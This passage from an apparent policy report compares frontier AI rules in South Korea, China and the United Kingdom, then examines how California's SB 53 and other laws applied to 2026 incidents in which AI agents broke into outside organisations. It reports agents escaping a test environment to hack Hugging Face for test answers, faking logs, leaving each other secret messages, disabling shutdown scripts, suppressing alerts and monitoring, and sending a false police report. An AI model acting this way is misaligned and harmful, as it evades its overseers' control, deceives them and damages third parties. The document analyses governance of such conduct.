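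Bae rejected calls to slow down, arguing that a country trying to catch up cannot ease off the way a leader can. He wanted Korea to accelerate AI development with working "brakes", according to 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지"*. His ministry's 2027 budget plan allocated more than 6 trillion won to AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion to safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1 (박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*).

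## China's rules for AI models

Unlike South Korea, which put its AI rules into one Act, China still had no national law devoted to AI in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Its ministries and regulators have issued narrower rules since 2022. Under these rules, a company must pass a government review before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, whereas developers in the EU and the American states decide for themselves when to release a model. But the review mainly checks whether the chatbot's answers are politically and socially acceptable. China deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control mostly in non-binding documents.

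### Binding rules without an AI law

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, can issue rules under existing statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information without waiting for the legislature. It first regulated recommendation algorithms, in 2022, and then deepfakes, in January 2023. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, it published draft rules on generative AI. The final version took effect four months later, on 15 August, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

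China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC issued with six other agencies, cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The provider has the same legal responsibility for the output as a producer of online content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, take it down, correct the model (for instance by retraining it) and tell the authorities. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request.

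Since September 2025, China's labelling rules have required AI-generated content to carry both a label that people can see or hear and a label in the file's metadata that software can read. Online platforms must check for the metadata label and warn users if it is present.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI that directs the state to support research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives developers no new duties. The amendment matters to AI companies mainly because it raised the maximum fine for the gravest violations to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), and the Interim Measures rely on the Cybersecurity Law for many of their penalties. Regulators can also suspend a service, which would cost a large company far more than the fine.

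### The review before release

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice this includes most chatbots open to the public. The April 2023 draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, was stricter in its wording. It required every provider to submit an assessment to the CAC before serving the public. The final text applied the requirement to fewer providers and dropped the word "before".

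The Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, normally means notifying the authorities, which is weaker than asking for a licence. But companies and officials have treated this filing as permission from the start. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone on 31 August 2023, once it had official clearance. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company tests its model against an official standard, or hires an assessor to do so. If it does the work itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign the report.
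2. It files the report with the cyberspace office in its province.
3. Officials examine the file and question the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that local CAC staff were putting batches of questions to models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, many of them about politics.
4. The national CAC completes the filing and adds the service to a public list. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in its product.

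An app that only calls a model already on the list goes through a shorter process, registering with the local office. The list also affects businesses that build on someone else's model, because they have to choose one that the CAC has already cleared. Foreign companies face the same review. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing to extend its AI service to tablets and laptops in China, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

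By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) put the number of national filings at 988 at the end of June, so the agency cleared about two services a day over the next four months. The notices include only services that succeeded, so nobody outside the government can tell how many companies failed, or how many changed their models to pass.

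### What the tests measure

The test standard comes from National Technical Committee 260, a standards body that works under the CAC's guidance. The committee's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) set the pass marks below, and a national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
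|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions for each of three checking methods | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

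"Acceptable" means free of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values". These include content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the image of the state, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Most of the others concern intellectual property, business ethics, privacy and reputation, and the last two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

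The last test in the table stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. The questions the chatbot should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so it must be able to discuss them in an approved way.

The pass marks make sense for content but not for catastrophic risk. A model that gives unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 risky questions still passes. That might be tolerable if the failures are rude or biased remarks, but not if they are instructions for making a nerve agent. A test made of single questions also doesn't show what an AI agent would do over several hours with access to a network.

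The 2024 document's general provisions do tell providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk that people will use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But these provisions are in chapter 4, and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a company can meet every assessed requirement without testing whether its model would help someone make weapons.

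The procedure also starts late, because Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory could train a dangerous model, give it to its own engineers and let it act on outside computers without filing anything. California, by contrast, receives summaries of such internal risks from the largest developers.

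Officials already examine models before release, so the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could change a standard, without a new statute, to test whether models help users with biological weapons. It may not have the staff to judge the results, though, since its experience is in policing online content.

### Where severe risks appear

China's main document on severe risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. National Technical Committee 260 has published a new version every September since 2024. The first version stated that no one could rule out future AI acquiring resources on its own, replicating itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 revision added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*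 (2026).

The third version, National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), goes beyond hypothetical dangers by citing industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities after detecting a test, or escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself in a "self-accelerating" way, and calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic risk. It also describes how an agent given a legitimate task might choose on its own to complete it through a cyberattack.

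The framework covers more than safety in the Western sense. It lists foreign export controls among the risks because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software, and it calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

The framework is guidance that no company has to follow. But regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company, as Wen Yuheng, a law professor, explained in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the text of a television interview. The same regulator decides whether a chatbot may launch, so companies have good reason to take the guidance seriously. However, they could not know in advance which parts an official would enforce, and outsiders could not check whether officials had enforced any of it.

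**Company commitments.** In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be more open about their precautions. Zhipu AI had already joined Western companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 in pledging to set limits on severe risks. Like the similar American pledges of 2023, these promises are unenforceable.

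**Laboratory frameworks.** Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a "red line" must not go into use until its developer has reduced the risk. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, and found none over a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. This testing produced a kind of evidence that the government's tests don't, but other developers had no duty to do it or to respect the lines.

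In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. According to The Straits Times, Beijing began to turn its principles into specific rules with these guidelines. They are weaker than the Interim Measures because they carry no penalties of their own.

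### How far policy changed in 2026

In a speech in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control and called for systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The September framework repeats these phrases almost word for word, so the speech quickly reached the people who write technical guidance.

Officials also became firmer about legislation. At the legislature's annual session in March, the justice minister, He Rong, promised only to speed up research on AI laws. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover the training and internal testing that the Interim Measures leave out. Wang gave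 no date, and China has delayed an AI law before. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025.

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative.

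Observers disagree about the significance of these developments. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written just after the July speech, credited Xi with raising technical AI safety to the "highest policy agenda". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the *Qiushi* essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

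Other evidence also supports the sceptical reading. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, even suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "feel the risks" that worried American developers. His suggestion seems hard to reconcile with preparing for a danger in advance. However, Thorbecke also cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, that calls the behaviour of agents potentially "untrustworthy".

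Chinese leaders now discuss loss of control openly and seem to want the state ready for it, but they have not accepted that readiness requires slower development. So far they have mostly changed their language and guidance. A better test will be whether the promised law requires developers to assess severe risks before they train a model or use it internally, and punishes those who don't.

### Which of the rules came before harm

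The content rules addressed a problem that Chinese officials had long known. They had censored the internet for decades, and chatbots had embarrassed them before. In 2017 Tencent withdrew two chatbots from its messaging service after users shared their unpatriotic replies, including a "no" from one that was asked if it loved the Communist Party. The CAC moved to extend this control to the new chatbots before they had spread. When its draft appeared in April 2023, Chinese companies had barely begun to open chatbots like ChatGPT to the public.

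China's 2025 labelling rules responded more directly to harm. Face-swapping apps had been popular in China since 2019, and criminals were using the technique by the time the rules appeared. In 2023, a man transferred 4.3 million yuan after a video call with someone who had used AI to take on a friend's face.

The provisions on weapons, self-replication and loss of control are the ones written in anticipation of harm. In 2024 the committee wrote about AI that copies itself and seeks power, and the agent guidelines came out two months before the break-ins of July 2026. China therefore addressed severe risks early, in some respects before California, but only in documents that developers could legally ignore.

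## The United Kingdom's promised law

Like China, the United Kingdom has dealt with severe AI risks without binding law, but it has tested frontier models for those risks much more thoroughly. The British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and founded a state institute to test the most capable models. In 2024 the government promised to regulate the companies that develop these models, but by early December 2026 it had not published a bill.

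### From the white paper to the promise

The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed no new regulator and no immediate legislation. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, would apply five principles to AI in their own fields. Like the EU's original proposal, this approach focused on uses of AI and made nobody responsible for general-purpose models. It was still in place in September 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

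Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, took the danger seriously but did not want to legislate yet. In October 2023 he asked how the state could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. A week later, at the Bletchley Park summit, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. Several leading companies agreed that governments could test their models before and after release, and Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute to do Britain's share of the testing.

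In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February and to define which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level. SB 53 later required the largest developers to have frameworks, but did not require them to keep this last promise.

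The Labour Party won the election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. In its first programme, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a bill within a year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an independent public body. Like SB 53, the bill would mostly have turned existing practice into law.

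The bill did not appear. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and narrowed its work to security risks, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. By that summer, ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and they had put it off until at least 2026.

### What the AI Security Institute does by agreement

AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), £80 million a year. Companies give it access to new models before release, sometimes with the safeguards reduced so that testers can see what the model can do. The testers check whether it could help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control. They also try to defeat its safeguards. The company receives the results and decides what to do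 about them. After release, AISI can test any publicly available model, including Chinese models that anyone can download.

This work has produced some of the best public evidence on severe risks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. The best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about 10% of the time in early 2024 and about 50% of the time by late 2025. In controlled tests of skills that a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, although some safeguards took much longer to defeat than others. In 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had fixed problems as a result.

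The institute's access to models has been less reliable than the Bletchley agreement suggested. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the institute test a model before release. Anthropic did so two months later, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of the safety tests. Google denied this. The commitments were voluntary, so no official had the power to settle the dispute.

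The most serious interruption came from the Trump administration, which had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release. It had reversed that request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and Washington to "retain access". He added in the statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that AISI was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

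### What ministers have said since the summer of 2026

Pressure for a law grew after AI agents broke into outside organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that by early September, members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Ministers have not ruled out legislation, but they have not committed to it either. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. But Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan told the Labour conference soon afterwards that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

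In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but put more weight on expert institutions. His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. This history is a good argument for AISI's staff and budget, but AISI lacks the inspectors' legal powers. The Act that created the first four inspectors gave them the right to enter mills and enforce the rules, whereas AISI's experts need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model.

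Much of the government's effort has gone into defence. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reports Narayan's view that testing alone was not enough. Two pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments, and officials are planning how to respond if an AI agent causes serious harm. These measures could limit the damage from an attack, whichever country the model comes from, but they do not require developers to test or contain their models.

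The nearest thing to a British frontier AI law is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones had proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill covers, to find out whether the definition included AI models and agents, according to UK Parliament's list of amendments. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment on AI-related cyber incidents. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

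In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the new clause as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and punish those that refuse. The clause could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Smith opposes the clause and complains that the government introduced it too late for proper scrutiny. If her reading is right, officials could gain powers that no American state has over developers. But those powers would depend on a model's connection to an essential service, so a model that only its developer used might fall outside them. Later regulations would have to settle much of the detail.

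Narayan had also told Parliament that the government was considering how organisations could report near misses. The American state laws mostly leave these out. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the bill was still before Parliament at the end of the month.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The committee did not treat the cyber bill as a substitute for a frontier AI law. It wrote that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when officials and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

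The committee listed ten gaps. The EU and California have already filled some of them, at least in part. Other gaps remain, and most countries, for example, still have no definition of acceptable risk and no special safeguards for models that anyone can download, which a developer can't take back once they are released. The committee also wanted a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, which would go well beyond the bill Kyle described in 2024.

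Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, made a similar case on 5 December. She called for independent researchers to examine models before release, as regulators do with aircraft and medicines, because "released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, 2026). The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

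### Why the bill has not come

Of the explanations for the delay, alignment with Washington fits the timing best. The government delayed the bill soon after President Trump took office in January 2025, and in February Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Labour had also produced no bill in the six months it governed while Joe Biden was president, but that is a short time to draft one.

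In December 2026, Reynolds based his argument more on dependence than on diplomacy. He said that because the leading developers are in the United States and China, a British law could do little to restrain them, and Britain might lose access to their models. Britain needs that access partly to find software flaws before attackers do. The fear is reasonable, because a company that finds British rules too demanding can stay out of the British market far more cheaply than the American or European one.

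The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the United Kingdom and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain its 7%. If everything else were equal, all the EU's extra rules together would account for only the difference of four percentage points. The effect of a British law would also depend heavily on what it required. Companies would have little reason to stay away if they had to send officials a safety framework that California already requires, but a compulsory test lasting several months might deter them.

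**Growth.** The government has made AI investment central to its economic policy, and in September 2025 it announced a technology agreement with the United States alongside large American investments in British data centres. This gave ministers a reason not to annoy the companies the bill would have covered. But the promised bill was aimed at a handful of developers, so it would have placed little direct burden on British businesses. The committee argues that growth is a reason to legislate, because people and firms will adopt AI more slowly if they don't trust it, and because Britain could sell its testing expertise abroad.

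In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners objected. Musicians, writers and film-makers protested, and Kidron led the House of Lords in repeated votes to make developers disclose which works they had used. Ministers planned to cover AI safety and copyright in one bill, so a fairly uncontroversial safety measure had to wait for the much harder copyright dispute to be settled. This explains some of the delay after mid-2025, but the government could have dealt with them in separate bills.

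Narayan has since cited copyright as a reason no bill is needed. At the Labour conference he said copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who called this overstated. A developer can train on works it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission will usually face a civil lawsuit from the owner, not prosecution. Copyright limits on training in Britain also do not address the main danger, because British hospitals and banks can use a model trained in California, and an agent running there can attack computers in Britain.

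**Voluntary access.** AISI's results are the strongest evidence for keeping access voluntary. Companies have let its staff examine unreleased models closely, and some have fixed what the staff found. A legal duty might make companies more guarded and limit their cooperation to what the law required. But the American request showed that this access also depends on a foreign government. A British statute would not fully solve that problem, since Washington could still restrict exports, but companies that withdrew their cooperation would face consequences. Narayan himself told Parliament that the government can't rely only on developers to assess their own risks.

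Dependence on American companies and the US government seems the most important of the four explanations by late 2026, though copyright seems to have caused some of the delay. The British government now hopes for international rules instead. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants it to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and has reserved the right to act at home before the talks finish. An agreement that included the United States and China would remove much of Reynolds's objection, but it could take years.

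### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom compared

| | South Korea | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | A statute with light penalties | Permission before release, aimed mostly at content | Expertise without a statute |
| Before release | The developer assesses its own model | Officials review chatbots meant for the public | AISI tests some models by agreement |
| Severe risks | The largest models need risk management | Mostly covered by non-binding guidance | AISI tests for them directly |
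| If a developer refuses | A fine of up to about $20,300, once the grace period ends | No lawful launch, and fines or suspension | No penalty under any frontier AI law |

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. In Britain, AISI might well discover the danger if the developer had given it access to the model, but it could not delay the release. Chinese officials could block a public launch, but their compulsory tests might never reveal the danger. In South Korea, a developer whose model met all three legal conditions would have to look for the danger itself, and could then release the model without the ministry's approval.

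Britain may have the easiest gap to close, because it already has a good testing team, which takes years to build, and still needs a law, which Parliament can pass in months. But the United Kingdom and South Korea both import most of their frontier models, and their laws can bind a foreign developer only as long as it wants to do business there.

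## How the laws performed when AI agents broke into outside organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The EU, California and South Korea already had frontier AI laws in force, and laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect in January 2027. California officials decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. OpenAI did report it to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models that a company is still testing.

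### What happened in 2026

OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents were using, and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

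The damage was limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, but the company found no effect on its other public models and datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

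Anthropic soon disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and Meta reported a similar case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), part of a lawsuit by four nonprofit groups, lists incidents that came to light in the autumn. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database. An Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. In another case, an Anthropic model got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

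Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there were. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases.

The best independent account of the July attack came from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, describes the terms. OpenAI limited the researchers to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI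 had been careless, though it is good evidence of what the agents did.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the break-in

On 10 August a California Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The table compares the facts of the attack with the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident.

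| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Access to or theft of a model's parameters that results in death or injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no known injury |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents deceived OpenAI; the increase in risk is debatable |

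Snow was clearly right about the first three. The injury requirement, which legislators added in the final amendments, excluded what would otherwise have been a clear case of loss of control.

The fourth is much harder to decide. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which is deception in the ordinary sense. The Act exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it, but this test measured hacking ability. Snow's conclusion therefore depends on the last condition, that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

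It is arguable whether the attack materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents did little damage, far short of 50 deaths, and acted only to do well in a test. But hundreds of them attacked another company for more than two days without their developer noticing. Agents that can do this to Hugging Face might do it to a hospital network or a power company, and SB 53 counts a large cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as a catastrophic risk. The Act also doesn't specify a baseline for the increase. If the baseline is what OpenAI believed about its models before the attack, the increase was surely material.

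A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but an attack by a company's own models has little in common with an ordinary data breach. The Anthropic and Meta cases did not meet the Act's conditions either, and neither did an incident in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

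In the Hugging Face case, the gap in the law had little effect, because OpenAI announced the attack anyway and a report under SB 53 would have been confidential. The gap matters more for the incidents that OpenAI did not announce. OpenAI counted more than 50 of these, and a rule requiring reports of near misses might have alerted the state to them months earlier.

A harder question about compliance arose in October, when OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). These agents were doing ordinary work, so the exemption for tests could not apply. If they used deception to weaken the monitoring, the only remaining question would be how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. The public cannot find out whether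 OpenAI reported the episode to the state.

**SB 53's other duties.** A developer can break SB 53 without a reportable incident, for example by not following its own safety framework. OpenAI's summaries of the risks from using its models internally are confidential too, so outsiders can't tell whether it had warned California about the weaknesses the agents exploited.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the legislators responsible for the law and chair of the Assembly committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In September the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, accused OpenAI of a second violation. It alleged that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model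 releases*). This duty applies whether or not anyone is hurt, unlike the incident rule.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because there were several ways to trigger the bill. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in showing that the veto was a mistake, but he is probably right about reporting.

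SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if autonomous behaviour that no user had requested demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The bill required neither deception nor an injury, which SB 53 requires for loss of control. OpenAI could still have argued that the agents' behaviour had not demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which began at mass casualties or $500 million in damage. But staying silent would have carried considerable legal risk.

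The claim is weaker if "covered" means "prevented". SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to be able to shut its models down, but a company that doesn't know its models have escaped wouldn't know to do so. The bill would also have required a full assessment only before a model was released or used for something other than training and testing. These models were being tested, so that requirement would not have applied.

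Other parts of SB 1047 might have helped. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked OpenAI's compliance with its safety protocol, and could have noticed that staff were ignoring parts of it. The duty to take reasonable care applied from the start of development, so it could have covered a badly isolated test environment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Mission Local that California could have "started to work around" problems such as mandatory audits. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Neither claimed that it would have stopped the attack.

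The attack weakened one argument for the veto. In August 2024, eight members of Congress from California had written to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". In September 2026, most of them declined to comment or did not reply. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna argued that Congress was the better place to regulate. The attack does not refute his argument, which is about which government should act, but Congress had passed no such law in the two years since the letter.

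### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation by early September. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, its commercial arm, in San Francisco.

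The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second lets the state act against conduct, such as polluting a river, that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. The complaint does not cite SB 53 on its first page or rely on it in the opening paragraphs, which set out the state's case.

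Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but removes them while it experiments, so its testing environment had to be secure. Bonta says it was not secure, and that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already got out. He also accuses the company of telling the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight when it did not follow its own internal policies. He says OpenAI answered the investigation's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

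Several of these allegations resemble breaches of SB 53's rules on misleading statements and on following a published framework. Bonta could still use that Act, because a practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. But the older laws have practical advantages:

- They are not limited to catastrophic risk, so Bonta does not have to show that the attack had anything to do with a threat to 50 lives.
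- A court can order OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53 provides only for a fine.
- OpenAI may have to give up profits from the practices and pay back money it obtained improperly.

The fines are small by comparison. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted every one of the 80 or so losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the total would be:

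80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could reach a much larger figure if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Either way, a court order about testing would probably cost the company more than the fines, because it could slow the development of new models.

Boone reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) gives a fuller version of the statement, in which OpenAI said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, told the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and set up a system for finding and disclosing misaligned behaviour. It also promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

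The reply is partly persuasive. Anthropic and Meta had break-ins too, and a developer that publishes its failures should not fare worse than one that hides them. A lawsuit that relies partly on a company's own disclosures could also make other companies publish less. But an industry-wide problem can still result from carelessness, and the reply does not address the charge that OpenAI misled people before the attack.

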